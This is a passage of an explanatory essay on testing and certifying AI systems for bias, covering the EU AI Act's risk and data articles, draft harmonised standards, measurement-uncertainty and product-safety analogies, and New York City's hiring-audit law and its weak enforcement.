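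Making real-world tests optional is a more serious weakness. Amsterdam did not discover that its corrected model's bias had reversed until it ran a live pilot. A provider often has less control over real-world results than Amsterdam did, because the customers who deploy its system decide how to use it and hold the records. That may be a reason to share the duty of real-world testing with them, but a test on the provider's own data cannot replace a real-world test.

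### Acceptable risk under the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring, education and welfare, to examine the data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. They must also state what they assume the data measure and identify gaps that would prevent them from complying with the Act. A separate article lets them process sensitive data to address biases, under strict conditions.

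The Act requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, so the data need not be perfect. A bank cannot find out whether each applicant it rejected would have repaid, but it can identify the missing outcomes as a gap and explain how it dealt with them. How much effort "the best extent possible" requires is open to argument.

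Article 9 requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and to eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. The provider must control the risks it cannot eliminate and give deployers the information they need. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must then be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand.

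Neither the Act nor prEN 18228, the draft standard for Article 9, defines an acceptable level of risk. The Greek standards body ELOT says on its page for the draft, *AI Risk Management*, that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk but that the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One provider of hiring software could accept a gap of three points and another a gap of twelve, and both criteria could be objective in the sense that anyone can check whether the model meets them.

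There are good reasons not to set a single numerical limit on bias in law. Missing a patient who needs treatment is worse than showing someone an irrelevant advert, and a limit that is reasonable for a large group may be impossible to test in a small one. But without a number, protection depends on how carefully someone examines the provider's reasons. According to Napolitano, most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit will assess their own compliance, without an external audit before release.

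### What a presumption of conformity covers

Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Journal. A provider may choose not to follow a standard, but then has to show in some other way that it complies.

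No provider can yet use this route to show that it has dealt with bias. Napolitano reports that the first AI Act standard appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 and covers quality management systems, the procedures by which a company runs its work. The public comment period for prEN 18228 ended in July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, and prEN 18283 reached that stage only in October. Articles 9 and 10 do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

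The European Commission described the checklist it will use to assess the standards in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The tests in the standards should be reproducible and show in an objectively verifiable way whether a system meets the legal requirements. The wording of the standards should leave "no room for arbitrary choices". The drafts on risk and bias are hard to reconcile with this last criterion because both leave important choices to providers. The Commission will have to decide whether a choice is still arbitrary if the provider has written down a reason for it.

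Following an existing international standard may not be enough either. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation, to support the Act's rules on quality management, but found it unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective differed fundamentally from the Act's. A company that already follows TS 12791 should therefore not assume that this will automatically count towards compliance with Article 10.

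Even once a standard is in force, the presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. Under Article 82, an authority can order a provider to act if a system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Discrimination law applies separately, so a rejected job applicant could still bring a claim against an employer whose software followed every standard.

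### Should standards bodies decide what is fair?

The EU has left technical details to standards since 1985. The law sets the essential requirements, and industry experts decide how to meet them. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, see clear advantages in this approach. Lawmakers cannot foresee every technical development, and standards bodies have more expertise and can react faster. Standards also help European lawmakers work with other countries, and companies that follow them know their legal position.

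The objection is that fairness is more than a technical detail. Whether a hiring model should satisfy equal opportunity or demographic parity cannot be settled by measurement, unlike how much weight a lift cable will hold. Davis and Schmidt argue that the Act in effect hands such questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. These bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer the questions themselves, and if they look for a consensus among groups with opposing interests, they may never find one. A standard could also be too vague to guide anyone, or too rigid for the many ways people use AI.

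According to published descriptions, prEN 18283 avoids part of this dilemma by letting the provider choose the metric. That makes agreement easier, but it moves the decision from a standards committee to a company with a financial interest in the result. Davis and Schmidt acknowledge that criticising this arrangement is easier than proposing a better one.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman about secrecy in the committee that is writing the AI standards. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the organisation objected that the public cannot find out who the members are, whose interests they represent or what their minutes contain, and that big technology companies prevail. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the organisation that the Commission was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC wrote or how they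 worked.

The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission must monitor such work in detail. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that responsibility and said that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee. But it refused to disclose more. The Court had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this ruling doesn't apply to drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

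This distinction may be legally sound, but it makes the text freely available only after the committee has made the main decisions, including which tests are mandatory and which are optional. A job applicant cannot formally object to a cited standard, although governments and the European Parliament still can.

The two sides also disagree about who dominates the committee. The Commission says, based on a March 2025 questionnaire, that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the members. The Commission has no official statistics, and a head count doesn't show who does most of the drafting. It also defends a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies will be the main users of the standards.

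Outsiders have some influence. During the public enquiry, anyone with an interest in a draft can comment through their national standards body without being a member, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). ETUC leads a group that tries to widen participation in the committee's work. When the committee circulated a working draft of prEN 18283 in March 2026, the unions had five weeks to respond and proposed more guidance on mitigating bias, according to CEN-CENELEC. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards in all fields, but an official evaluation found that the cost and length of the process still make it hard for such groups to take part.

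On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request concerns the organisations that develop the harmonised standards.

A more open committee would not make individual companies' choices public. Napolitano objects that only the provider and the authorities would see the bias profile. People have some rights to an explanation of an automated decision, but no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose or how large a gap it considered acceptable. They may therefore depend on outsiders to discover discrimination. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France, women made up 93% of the people who saw Facebook adverts for preschool teachers and 6% of those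 who saw adverts for mechanics. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France later ruled that Facebook's system was discriminatory. Meta, its owner, rejected the French ruling and argued that the system finds the people most interested in each advert.

Global Witness could run its investigation because anyone can buy an advert on Facebook, but a rejected job applicant usually cannot run an employer's screening software. Under the current draft, the applicant also would not learn whether the software's provider had accepted a gap of three points or twelve.

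## Writing a claim the evidence supports

An organisation that has tested a model usually has to describe the result to others, such as customers, regulators or the people the model will assess. "We tested for bias" and "this model is fair" could both describe the same test, but a reader would rely on them very differently. Schwartz and colleagues wrote that trustworthy AI depends partly on whether a system "does what is claimed". People can check this only if the claim is specific enough for evidence to show it is false.

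### Four claims of rising strength

A procedural claim is that the developer followed a stated process, such as choosing the metric before testing. A measured claim is that a named metric was within a stated tolerance on named data. A conditional claim adds that the metric stays within that tolerance if the errors in the data are no larger than a stated size. A general claim is that the system is fair or trustworthy.

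| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who could check it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Dated records of each step | An auditor who can see the records | Staff skipped a step or wrote the records afterwards |
| Measured | The data, the model's decisions and the formula | Anyone who has all three | The calculation is wrong, or the developer used other data |
| Conditional | The same, plus a calculation of the worst case and evidence about the size of the errors | A statistician for the calculation, and independent reviewers for the errors | The calculation leaves out a worse case that fits the stated errors |
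| General | Agreement on what fairness requires, and evidence about every group, use and data error | Nobody, by measurement alone | The system treats any group unfairly in any use |

A procedural claim is the easiest to audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) has auditors check a system against written criteria, including how the organisation governs it and assesses its risks. But the framework sets no limit on the gap between groups, and a presumption of conformity based on prEN 18283 would not set one either.

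If the errors are larger than the conditional claim assumes, the claim is still true but provides no information about the model. A developer could therefore make a true but useless claim by assuming tiny errors, so evidence for the size of the errors matters as much as the calculation.

There is no test for the general claim that a model is unbiased. A court can decide whether a particular practice was unlawful, but Schwartz and colleagues noted in 2022 that US regulators and courts had no uniform way to measure unlawful bias in lending, housing and employment.

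### A model statement

Suppose the developer in the running example set a tolerance of five percentage points for the gap in true positive rates. A statement that the evidence supports might read:

> The developer tested version 2 of the model on the records of 2,000 people who applied in 2025, 1,000 from each group. The model selected 400 of the 500 people recorded as qualified in group A and 320 of the 400 in group B. The true positive rate was 80% in both groups, so the recorded gap is within the five-point tolerance the developer set before the test. But assessors may have recorded some qualified people in group B as unqualified. If they did this to up to 100 people and made no other mistakes, group B's true rate is between 64% and 84%. It could be 16 points below group A's, so the test does not establish that the true gap is within the tolerance. Overall, the model selected 50% of group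 A and 44% of group B. The developer did not compare applicants by age, disability or religion, or by combinations of these with group A or B. The developer will repeat the test before using the model in another region and after any change to the model or to how assessors judge qualifications.

The second paragraph needs a reason for choosing 100, such as the result of a recheck. Without the selection rates, a reader who cares about demographic parity would not learn about the six-point difference.

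The developer could make a conditional claim with a smaller number. If assessors misrecorded no more than 26 qualified people in group B and made no other mistakes, the true gap among these applicants is at most five points.

A recheck could show whether that condition is realistic. Suppose independent reviewers re-examine a random 70 of the 600 people in group B recorded as unqualified. If they find no mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 25 of the 600 records are wrong. If they find even one, the limit rises to about 40, which is too many. The recheck also depends on the reviewers recognising mistakes, which they may fail to do if they share the assessors' prejudices.

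These results describe only the 2,000 people in the records. For future applicants of the same kind, the 95% interval for the gap extends about 5.3 points on either side of the estimate, even if every record is correct. The gap is within the tolerance on the recorded data, but claiming the same for future applicants would require about 11% more records with the same result.

### What measurement science can teach

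Laboratories have long had to report how far a result might be wrong. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures recognised that countries had no agreed way to do this, and its work led to the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM. The JCGM, a joint committee of eight international organisations, maintains the guide. According to JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a measurement is complete only if it comes with a statement of its uncertainty. One of its examples gives the mass of a weight as 100.02147 grams, plus or minus 0.00079, and states the level of confidence and how the laboratory calculated the range.

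The guide distinguishes two ways of evaluating uncertainty. Type A uses statistics from repeated observations. Type B uses other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate or experience with an instrument. Each source of uncertainty becomes a standard deviation, and in the simplest case the laboratory combines them as

$$u = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}$$

Doubling $u$ usually gives an interval with about 95% confidence.

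For group B's true positive rate, sampling error contributes about 2 points. The possible recording errors allow any rate from 64% to 84%. If all these values were equally likely, their standard deviation would be $20/\sqrt{12}$, or about 5.8 points. Combining the two contributions gives $u = 6.1$ points and an interval from 62% to 86%.

Nothing in the records supports treating the values as equally likely, so this interval's confidence level doesn't make it more informative than the bounds. If assessors overlooked people with unusual careers and the model rejects such people, the true rate is close to 64%. JCGM notes that Type B evaluations usually draw on "comparatively reliable information", which a developer rarely has about assessors' mistakes. Reporting the range without a probability is more honest.

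The comparison with measurement science also fails in other ways:

- The guide is mainly about well-defined physical quantities. To measure a steel bar to the nearest micrometre, a laboratory must specify the temperature and pressure. People can disagree about what "qualified" means however carefully they specify it.
- A laboratory can check a scale against a weight of known mass. A developer has no reference set of applicants whose true qualifications everyone accepts.
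- The guide says that an evaluation of uncertainty cannot take account of an unrecognised systematic effect, and that its measures are not intended to cover mistakes in recording data. For a biased dataset, these may be the largest errors.

A fairness report could therefore follow the guide's rules and still miss the main problem. The guide's rules on reporting are more useful. Under them, a laboratory should list every source of uncertainty, explain how it evaluated each one, and give enough detail for someone to update the result when new information appears.

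Measurement science also has a method for deciding whether a product meets a limit. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) distinguishes the consumer's risk of accepting a bad item from the producer's risk of having a good one rejected. A tester can reduce the consumer's risk by setting an acceptance limit stricter than the tolerance. With a tolerance of ten points and an uncertainty of five, for example, a model would pass only if its measured gap were five points or less. The producer and the consumer often agree on the limit. For hiring software, the two parties would be the vendor and the employer, but applicants, who are most likely to suffer from a bad model, have no part in the agreement.

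### What product safety can teach

Product safety starts from the premise that some risk always remains. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the standards body IEC, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines it almost identically and bases acceptable risk on society's current values.

The guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when the word means only protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. It recommends replacing the word, wherever possible, with a description of what the product does. A "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet", and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one. By the same reasoning, a vendor should replace "fair hiring model" with "equal recorded true positive rates for men and women".

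Going further and defining fairness as freedom from unacceptable bias would be a mistake, because the guide treats risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, regardless of who suffers it. The model in the running example wrongly rejects 180 people recorded as qualified, 100 from group A and 80 from group B. Suppose another model wrongly rejects 20 from group A and 140 from group B. It harms fewer people in total, but it rejects 35% of group B's qualified people and only 4% of group A's, so a fairness claim has to report the two groups separately.

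Injuries are also easier to notice than wrongful rejections. Someone hurt by a faulty ladder knows about it, and investigators can examine the ladder, but a qualified applicant rejected by a model may never learn that a model was involved. ISO/IEC warns that a lack of recorded accidents does not necessarily mean a low risk, and this warning applies even more strongly to harms that nobody records.

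### A narrow claim in practice: New York's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to publish a summary of bias test results for automated tools they use to screen applicants or employees seeking promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must notify candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023.

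The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) sets out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. In the running example, the ratio is 0.88 for group B. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Wrong labels cannot distort the ratio, and anyone with the number of applicants and selections in each group can check it. But a reader can't tell from the ratio whether the tool rejected qualified people. The law also doesn't require results by age or disability.

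Ratios are unstable for small groups. In the department's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. To avoid false alarms, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still explain the omission and give the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio.

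The same example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1, depending on how many of them the tool selected. That assumption is extreme, but auditors cannot narrow the range by inferring the missing information, because DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) forbids it.

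Auditors may also combine data from several employers and different kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found significant disparities for individual positions that disappeared in the combined data. Invented figures show how this can happen:

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
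| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this misses differences elsewhere in the scores. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but the 20 highest scorers all belong to group A. The ratio of the two shares is 1, yet an employer who interviews the top 20 will see nobody from group B. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

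### What happened when employers published

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year searching for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published one, although an industry report had found that more than 98% used software to manage applications.

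That gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply, so a company without an audit may be exempt or may be violating the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" in an earlier study.

At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8 in a smaller collection of audits. Both results can be true because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be included in the 53%. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Where the reports gave the number missing, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the missing people belonged to the group in question. The figure was 28% if the missing people had the same mix of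 groups as everyone else.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real records, and the department set no requirements for how to produce it. One audit used randomly generated scores, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate.

The city did little to correct such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also phoned the city's hotline to test its handling of complaints about hiring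 tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The law was still in force in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) described the comptroller's findings for employers.

The law does help, because without it the public would have even fewer figures and researchers could not have found these faults. But a narrow claim is useful only if it describes the tool as the employer uses it and someone checks the claim.

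### Should a standard set numerical limits?

New York's law sets no limit for the ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though discrimination law might still forbid that use. A fixed limit would prevent providers from choosing a tolerance that their product happens to meet, and it would let buyers compare products. It would also fit the usual practice in product safety. ISO/IEC advises committees to set performance requirements that others can verify, such as a maximum stopping distance for a vehicle at a given speed.

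A fixed limit on a bias measure can mislead because the same number can mean different things. If a model selects 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92 and passes the four-fifths rule, although the second group's rejection rate is five times as high. If it selects 5% and 3.9%, the ratio is 0.78 and fails, although the rates differ by about one point. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that a bias threshold tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another, and recommends setting it separately for each deployment. Limits also encourage people to select favourable data, which researchers call "discrimination-hacking". People may also treat a pass as proof of legality, although the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

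These objections are strongest against a single limit for every use of AI. Product safety instead has general standards for basic principles and separate standards for particular products. Similarly, a general standard on bias could specify how to test and report, and a standard for CV-screening software could set a maximum gap between groups. The CV-screening standard would also need to specify the metric, the minimum number of people tested in each group and the size of the recording errors that providers must allow for. Otherwise a provider could meet the limit by testing too few people or by assuming that its records are perfect. Choosing the maximum gap would still be a judgement about fairness, but people could see and dispute it.

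### How many caveats does a certificate need?

The two fields give different advice on how much to disclose. JCGM prefers too much information to too little, while ISO/IEC warns that unnecessary information makes people pay less attention to essential warnings. JCGM's readers include scientists who may want to repeat the calculation, whereas ISO/IEC's include people using power tools, who need to know how to avoid injury.

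The case for a short certificate is that an employer choosing between two products is unlikely to read forty pages of limitations. If every certificate lists every conceivable error, a careful test and a careless one will look much the same. A vendor could also use a long list to shift the blame to the customer.

But people easily exaggerate a bare result, as happened in New York. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor who wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green for "clear". One news outlet reported that the law made companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", but an impact ratio can't prove that.

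A certificate can be short and still include the caveats that might change a reader's decision, if the full calculations are in a separate document. One useful caveat is a limit on the number of recording errors, because an employer can ask whether the real number is likely to be higher. "Results may vary" doesn't help, since it applies to every test. For the running example, two sentences would be enough: "The recorded true positive rates were equal in groups A and B. If assessors wrongly recorded 27 or more qualified people in group B as unqualified, the true gap could exceed our five-point tolerance."
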